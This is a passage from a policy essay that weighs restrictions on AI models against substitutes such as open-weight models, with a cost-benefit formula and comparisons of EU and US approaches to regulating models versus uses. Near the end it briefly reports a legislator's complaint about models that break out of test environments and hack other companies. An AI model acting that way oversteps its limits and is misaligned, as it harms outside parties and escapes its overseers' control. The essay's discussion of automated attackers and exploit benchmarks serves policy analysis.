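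The share blocked, b, is the hardest input to estimate. Anthropic's automated attacker completed only 5% of its tasks with Fable 5, but it represents one method of attack rather than a population of criminals. For someone Fable 5 blocks, the best substitute may be Opus 4.8 rather than an open-weight model. Opus 4.8 was easier to misuse than Fable 5, and anyone could use it without buying hardware.

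### Whether trying to restrict models is practical

Rescorla, a security engineer, thinks that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is impractical. In a July 2026 draft, he grants that safeguards on hosted models are modestly effective, but argues that a well-funded attacker will use an open-weight model instead. A restriction can then at most make the attacker pay for computing and accept results slightly behind the best. He would focus on limiting the damage by securing hospitals, power systems and widely used open-source software, and by controlling the materials needed for weapons.

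His argument is strongest for harms that existing open-weight models can already cause, since no rule can remove Kimi K3 from the computers that hold it. But "slightly behind" understated the lag in July, when K3 built no full exploits on a test where the leading US models built 20. His conclusion also applies only to sophisticated users. He expects explicit images to be significantly harder to produce when mainstream platforms enforce their rules on them, which could reduce the number made.

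In the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* (2025), Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue that because nobody can recall a released model, developers should publish weights only when there is credible evidence that the risks can be managed. Under their proposal, safety institutes would set thresholds and test models against specific threats, and more capable models would have to meet stricter conditions. They do not want to end open release, which they credit with wider access and faster research.

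The two sides are partly talking about different models. Rescorla is mainly concerned with models that are already available, while graded release applies to future ones. Each decision to publish weights affects how good the best substitute will be next year, so the next decision still matters even though open-weight models already exist.

Graded release has a serious weakness because the least cautious capable developer decides what everyone can download. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025, when Anthropic kept Claude Opus 4 closed and warned of a potentially high risk that it could help with weapons, while DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which outscored Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Moonshot's cuts to K3.1 Pro achieved less than they might have for the same reason. Cautious developers can still slow the overall pace if only a few labs are near the frontier. Z.ai at first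 gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, as Axios reported in August, but by mid-October Epoch AI counted it as the leading open-weight model on its cyber index.

Restrictions on closed models may also limit the models that users turn to instead. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain K3's weak hacking skills. A model trained on a closed model's answers will learn little about subjects the closed model refuses to discuss. Rescorla notes that Anthropic has accused Moonshot of collecting more than three million exchanges with Claude. But if distillation did hold K3 back, the effect was brief, since K3.1 Pro was much better at exploits three months later.

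The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. Unlike Rescorla, it treats the availability of dangerous models as something these groups can still influence. Including distributors is useful because they affect how easily a beginner can find a substitute. A website that hosts models could refuse versions with their safeguards removed, which would keep some beginners from finding a copy, though a skilled attacker would find one elsewhere. The study also makes nine falsifiable predictions about the first such attack, more than most arguments on either side offer.

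### Weighing misuse against legitimate use

So far the calculation has ignored honest users. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, propose two ratios for judging whether a restriction is worth what it costs them. The value ratio compares how much harm the misuse does with how much good the legitimate use does:

value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

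The targetedness ratio compares how hard the restriction hits each group:

targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught) × (average effect on those misuses ÷ average effect on those uses)

Multiplying the two gives the harm prevented for each unit of legitimate value lost. A result above 1 means the restriction does more good than harm.

In the same invented example, suppose each success does $50,000 of harm. At a success rate of 20%, an average attempt does $10,000. Suppose also that a million honest users each get $100 of value from the model. The value ratio is then (1,000 ÷ 1,000,000) × (10,000 ÷ 100), or 0.1, so the model does ten times as much good as harm. The restriction catches 90% of misusers and 1% of honest users. Moving to the substitute cuts the misusers' success rate by 40%, from 20% to 12%. Suppose the honest users who move also lose 40% of the value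 they were getting. The targetedness ratio is 90, and multiplying it by the value ratio gives 9. The restriction prevents $3.6 million of harm and destroys $400,000 of value.

If the same restriction affected 20% of honest users, it would cost them $8 million and the product would fall to 0.45. The breadth of a block therefore matters a great deal, even on a model whose misuse is expensive.

A better substitute reduces both the misuse a restriction prevents and the value honest users lose. If the substitute's success rate rose to 19%, blocked misusers would lose only 5% of their success. If honest users also lost only 5% of their value, the product would still be 9, but the net benefit would drop from $3.2 million to $400,000. Vetting and monitoring cost money however good the substitute is, so even a well-targeted restriction can stop being worth running.

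Honest users may also find it harder to switch. Rescorla notes that the best open-weight models come from Chinese labs, which American and European organisations may be unable to trust, especially for national security work. Criminals are unlikely to share this concern. However, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic whom the same article quotes, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

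Anderljung and Hazell usually prefer to limit harm after misuse occurs or punish the people responsible, since by then it is clearer how the model was used. They think restricting capabilities is justified when those later measures are too weak, the possible harm is large, and the restriction leaves most legitimate use unaffected. Fraudulent emails are a poor candidate for restriction because a filter cannot easily tell them from marketing. Models that predict toxins are a better candidate, although some people would get around the controls by training their own. Anderljung and Hazell still see value in reducing the number of people who can cause that much harm.

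### When a few months are worth the cost

A restriction on a single model prevents misuse only until an equally good substitute exists. But developers keep releasing stronger models. If each new model is restricted and has a six-month lead over the substitutes, attackers who rely on substitutes stay about six months behind for as long as this pattern holds.

In cybersecurity, whether the months gained by restricting a model protect anyone depends on how many flaws defenders repair in that time. Only a small share of Glasswing's findings have a recorded fix, so funding maintainers might improve safety more than another month of restriction would.

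A lead over substitute models also matters more when a single successful attack would do enormous damage. Six months is too short to build much new capacity for making vaccines, but it might be long enough for DNA suppliers to update their screening lists. Even a small reduction in the chance of a pandemic could justify considerable inconvenience to biologists, but only if the substitute is worse at the dangerous steps, and nobody has published a good measurement of that difference.

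Restricting other models no longer preserves any lead on the Firefox exploits that GLM-5.3 built. Mozilla would gain more by delivering fixes to users sooner after publishing them.

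## Whether rules should target the model or its use

AI companies adopted most of the restrictions described so far voluntarily, and can drop them. A legislature that wants lasting restrictions has to decide what they should apply to. It could favour specialised systems over general-purpose ones, regulate what people do with AI whichever model they use, or regulate the most capable models whatever their stated purpose.

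### Favouring specialised systems

In testimony published by openparliament.ca, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, told Canada's parliament that an AI law should cover general-purpose systems in particular. He said they could be the most dangerous if misused and their harms are the hardest to predict. He added that such a law would encourage developers to build specialised systems instead, which he thought would suit most users, since most applications in business, science and medicine involve one kind of question. He suggested that developers could specialise a large language model to cover only a few subjects, which would make it "much more innocuous".

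In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that very capable AI need not be a single general agent. It could be a large collection of services, each with a bounded task, and some of them could build others. He was mainly worried about losing control of a powerful agent, but his proposal might also reduce misuse, because someone who got into one service would not get the abilities of the rest.

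In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. He wants governments to prevent that combination through limits on computing power and strict legal liability, but to let developers build powerful tools that lack at least one of the three.

This position is appealing because few people need every ability in one model, and a criminal who gained access to a radiologist's AI assistant with no knowledge of malware would get no help writing it.

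The drug-discovery exercise is a problem for this view because MegaSyn was narrow and still proposed nerve agents. A law could deal with that by making exceptions for specialised systems in hazardous fields. Defining "specialised" is harder. Bengio had in mind a model that knows less, but developers usually specialise a model by training it further, which leaves most of its knowledge in place and made GPT-6 Cyber better at attacking software. Filtering the training data or distilling a new model comes closer to what Bengio described, but researchers have mostly tested these methods on small models. A law would therefore have to reward developers for removing dangerous abilities, because rewarding them for giving a model a narrow purpose would also reward the developer of GPT-6 Cyber.

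Some narrow skills may also require broad training first, as Michaud and colleagues found with toy networks. If this is also true of useful skills, someone would still have to build a general model and keep it secure, even if the public used only specialised ones.

### Regulating what people do with AI

Wang and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model is usually a poor thing to regulate. They give four reasons:

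- **Its uses have little in common.** Software that scores job applicants, borrowers or tenants raises similar worries about fairness, so one set of rules can cover all of it. A general model may write children's stories in one place and legal documents in another.
- **It is hard to evaluate.** Developers can check a task-specific model against examples whose answers they know. A general model has no single task to check, and benchmark questions often differ from the work people give it.
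- **It raises new legal problems.** These include copyright, defamation and help with weapons. Each has its own body of law and its own experts.
- **Many companies share responsibility for it.** One may train the model, another adapt it, and a third build it into a product. A court may then struggle to establish which of them caused the harm.

A rule that applies to every use of a model has to rely on what those uses share, mostly technical facts such as the amount of computation used in training. Wang and colleagues call the resulting rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". For example, a computing threshold can cover a harmless climate model but exclude a bot that spreads misinformation and took little computation to train.

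Technical rules also encourage evasion. When the EU regulated crops altered with recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. Those crops may be at least as risky as the regulated ones. Wang and colleagues would therefore regulate the function and consequences of an AI system and use technical thresholds sparingly.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the related argument in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) that more of the defences against misuse should be placed where attacks arrive. A model asked for a persuasive email often can't tell whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, because the harmful part may be a link that the user adds later. An email filter can examine that link. The tests of phone-operating agents lend this argument some support, since most agents refused openly abusive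 requests more often than fraudulent ones.

Regulating use works best on people who have something to lose. An inspector can visit an employer that screens applicants with AI, and a court can fine the employer. But the Russian espionage group that used Claude was already breaking the law in the countries it attacked, so another law against the same conduct would hardly have deterred it.

Wang and colleagues' partial answer is to regulate the whole "risk chain", the steps from a harmful intention to the harm. In biology, an attacker needs an idea, then genetic data, then a living organism, and then has to grow, test and release it. A regulator would work out what makes each step difficult, which existing laws depend on that difficulty, and whether AI is reducing it. AI might reduce it by merging steps, finding a route that avoids controlled materials, or making the work faster and cheaper.

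Rules on suppliers can stop an attacker who ignores the law if the attacker depends on a supplier who obeys it, such as a DNA company that screens its orders. Rules that depend on keeping knowledge scarce, such as removing methods from published papers, look weaker now that novices with AI have done so well on written biology problems. Rules on materials and laboratories have held up better, at least against beginners. Hackers depend on fewer suppliers, because they may need only a computer and somebody else's unpatched software.

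### Regulating the most capable models

Wang and colleagues accept that some harms are too large to deal with afterwards, and they allow technical rules as a last resort on three conditions: regulating use must be impractical, the harm must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the rule's benefits must exceed its costs. They compare catastrophic misuse with nuclear safety, where governments control materials and facilities directly rather than wait for an accident.

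The think tank Third Way similarly argues in *Check Before Launch* for mandatory vetting of the most powerful AI models, pointing out that the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public. It notes that CAISI, the government's testing body, has a budget of $15 million, too little to assess models systematically.

A rule on the most capable models is comparatively easy to enforce because only a few companies build them. It also reaches misuse that no rule on use could, since a model's safeguards affect every user, whether a student or a spy. Such a rule applies regardless of the model's purpose. GPT-6 Cyber is meant for defense, but an attacker who got access to it would care only about its abilities.

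However, such a rule would miss many specialised tools. A protein-design tool can be dangerous even if it cost little to train, and many of the tools that RAND rated Red are open source. An American rule also cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing a model's weights.

Another question is whether anyone can judge a model before people use it. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, would have made developers assess before release whether a model could cause or enable critical harm. Wang and colleagues object that such an assessment leaves out how users and organisations behave. This objection is strong for hiring, where the same model may be fair in one company's process and unfair in another's. It is weaker for hacking, because a model that can take over a test network by itself has shown an ability that depends much less on who is using it. Its success against a defended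 target will still vary.

### "Intended purpose" in EU law

The EU's AI Act began as a law about the uses of AI. It defines a system's intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", as shown by the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name.

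*General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) traces this idea to product safety law, where the same object may have to meet different standards depending on what it is for. A synthetic fabric has to meet one European standard if it is sold for reinforcing roads and another if it is sold for dams. Consumer law is similar. A French court cancelled the sale of a pony that was two centimetres taller than advertised, because the buyer wanted it for competitions with a height limit.

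The AI Act classifies systems as high-risk partly by their intended purpose, and high-risk systems are subject to duties such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight. Most of the high-risk uses on the original list involved helping to decide who gets a job, a school place, a benefit or a visa. This made sense for the software that legislators had been reading about, such as a program that predicted whether defendants would reoffend.

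Classifying AI systems by intended purpose works badly for a general-purpose model because the model has no single purpose. GPT-3 came out in June 2020, ten months before the European Commission published its first draft of the AI Act, but the draft was still built around intended purposes. Boine and Rolnick also criticise the assumption that a system is dangerous only if somebody deploys it in a sensitive setting. This is the most important flaw for misuse. A chatbot for writing birthday messages isn't deployed in a sensitive setting, but if it runs on a capable general model with weak restrictions, a criminal may be able to misuse it. The Act does require providers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, but only for systems classified as high-risk.

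Legislators responded to ChatGPT by adding separate rules for general-purpose models to the EU AI Act. These were among the most disputed parts of the Act, and negotiators settled them in December 2023 after a 36-hour session, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). Developers of these models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, must also test them with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties apply whatever the model's intended purpose.

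The Act therefore has rules on both uses and models, and the rules on models, though added later, took effect first. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. The main duties for high-risk uses were due a year later, but the EU postponed them this summer, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws. The ban on nudification apps is already in force.

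### A provider that excludes high-risk uses

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* that some providers were already excluding high-risk uses to reduce their exposure to the Act. Suppose a company sells a general-purpose chatbot to businesses under terms that forbid using it to choose between job applicants. A manager at one customer ignores the terms, pastes in 200 applications and asks for the best ten. Once the high-risk duties apply, the law would treat this case roughly as follows.

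1. Recruitment is not part of the chatbot's intended purpose, so the chatbot company has not supplied a high-risk system. This holds only if its other material agrees with its terms. If it advertised the chatbot to recruiters, the advertisements would count as evidence of its purpose too.
2. The manager's employer has changed the purpose to a high-risk one. Under Article 25, the employer becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties, including testing and documentation.
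3. The chatbot company would normally have to help the new provider with technical information. Article 25 releases it from this if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.
4. Whoever developed the underlying model keeps the separate duties for general-purpose models.

The employer could therefore be responsible for a system it did not build and knows little about, possibly without realising that the manager had used it this way. Bertuzzi warns of significant risk for companies that don't keep track of how their staff use AI. The rule has some justification, since the employer chose the use and the chatbot company had forbidden it. But it gives the chatbot company much more reason to prohibit a use than to enforce the prohibition.

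A fraudster might instead use the model to write messages for a romance scam. Fraud is not on the list of high-risk uses, and a fraudster would not prepare technical documentation even if it were. The prohibition in the terms helps only if the company enforces it, for example by blocking the requests or closing the account. The concept of intended purpose mainly divides responsibility among businesses trying to comply, so most of the Act's protection against deliberate misuse of a general model has to come from the duties that apply to the model itself.

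### What the US bills would control

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three US bills on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. In early December 2026, the bills were either before Congress or still in draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Main control | Who would test the models |
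|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Models must meet safety standards set by the government | Government evaluators inside AI companies |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Independent verification organisations |
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations |

These rules apply to models, so a developer could not avoid them by excluding dangerous uses from its terms, as it might in Europe. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, because evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release. It would also let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of the act would not take effect for 18 months, which is longer than the time since Claude Mythos Preview, but the power to halt a dangerous model would begin almost immediately.

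The bills address more than misuse. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. That fits the break-in at Hugging Face much better than it fits a criminal telling a model to steal data. In her office's announcement of the outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, complained of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

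The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsor has since revised, dealt with misuse more directly. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One way a risk can qualify is if the model helps someone develop or release a cyber, biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, provided the help is "not otherwise publicly available".

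That condition is a legal version of uplift. Under it, the same model could become less of a legal concern as open-weight models catch up with it, even though the weapon would be just as dangerous. The size threshold leaves most everyday misuse to other laws. A scam network like the one in Poipet, which robs many people of modest sums, would fall far below the threshold.

How a model is used still matters under the July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which called for enough risk reduction that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Estimating those benefits requires knowing what people do with the model. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised the July version for licensing outside organisations to judge developers' safety plans instead of writing technical standards into law. This would make it easier for the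 rules to keep up with new models, but the rules' effect would depend heavily on how strict those organisations were.

Congress has also considered dividing regulation between the federal government and the states. A draft bill from June, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. This would have given the federal government more control over models while still letting states regulate many uses. None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws, so a state could regulate both models and their uses.

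### What evidence could settle

People who favour specialised systems assume that developers can remove dangerous abilities without losing too many useful ones. A large developer could test this by training a filtered or modular version of a leading model and giving outside experts several months to restore the missing abilities. Companies could also test Bengio's claim that most applications need only one kind of knowledge by measuring how many subjects a typical business account covers in a month. A hospital whose staff mostly ask about medicine and scheduling would lose little by switching to a narrower model, but if they also use it for contracts, translation and code, the hospital would need several models or have to give up some of those uses.

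Supporters and critics of model-level rules disagree about whether pre-release tests predict harm. Researchers could compare models' test scores with the attacks people later carry out with them, but companies restrict the models that score highest, which skews the comparison. Open-weight models would allow a fairer comparison because anyone can use them, though investigators would have to trace attacks back from the victims to the model.

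The case for regulating use depends on whether the later steps in an attack remain difficult. Repeating the Cambridge trial with current models, and with both trained biologists and novices, would show whether the need for laboratory skill still stops people. Regulators could also measure how often DNA suppliers catch dangerous orders that look unfamiliar. For hacking, they would need to know how quickly organisations fix newly discovered flaws. If these barriers are holding, rules on laboratories, suppliers and software makers could prevent much of the harm without restricting models, but the case for controlling the model becomes stronger if they are failing.

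A better count of who causes harm, and with which AI tools, would also help. Almost all the detailed records come from companies that sell general-purpose models. If dedicated apps and small specialised tools cause much of the damage, laws aimed only at frontier developers would not cover it. But a count of past incidents can't establish how likely a first AI-assisted pandemic is. People who agree on every incident so far could still disagree about whether to require approval for the next model, because some give more weight to a disaster that has never happened.
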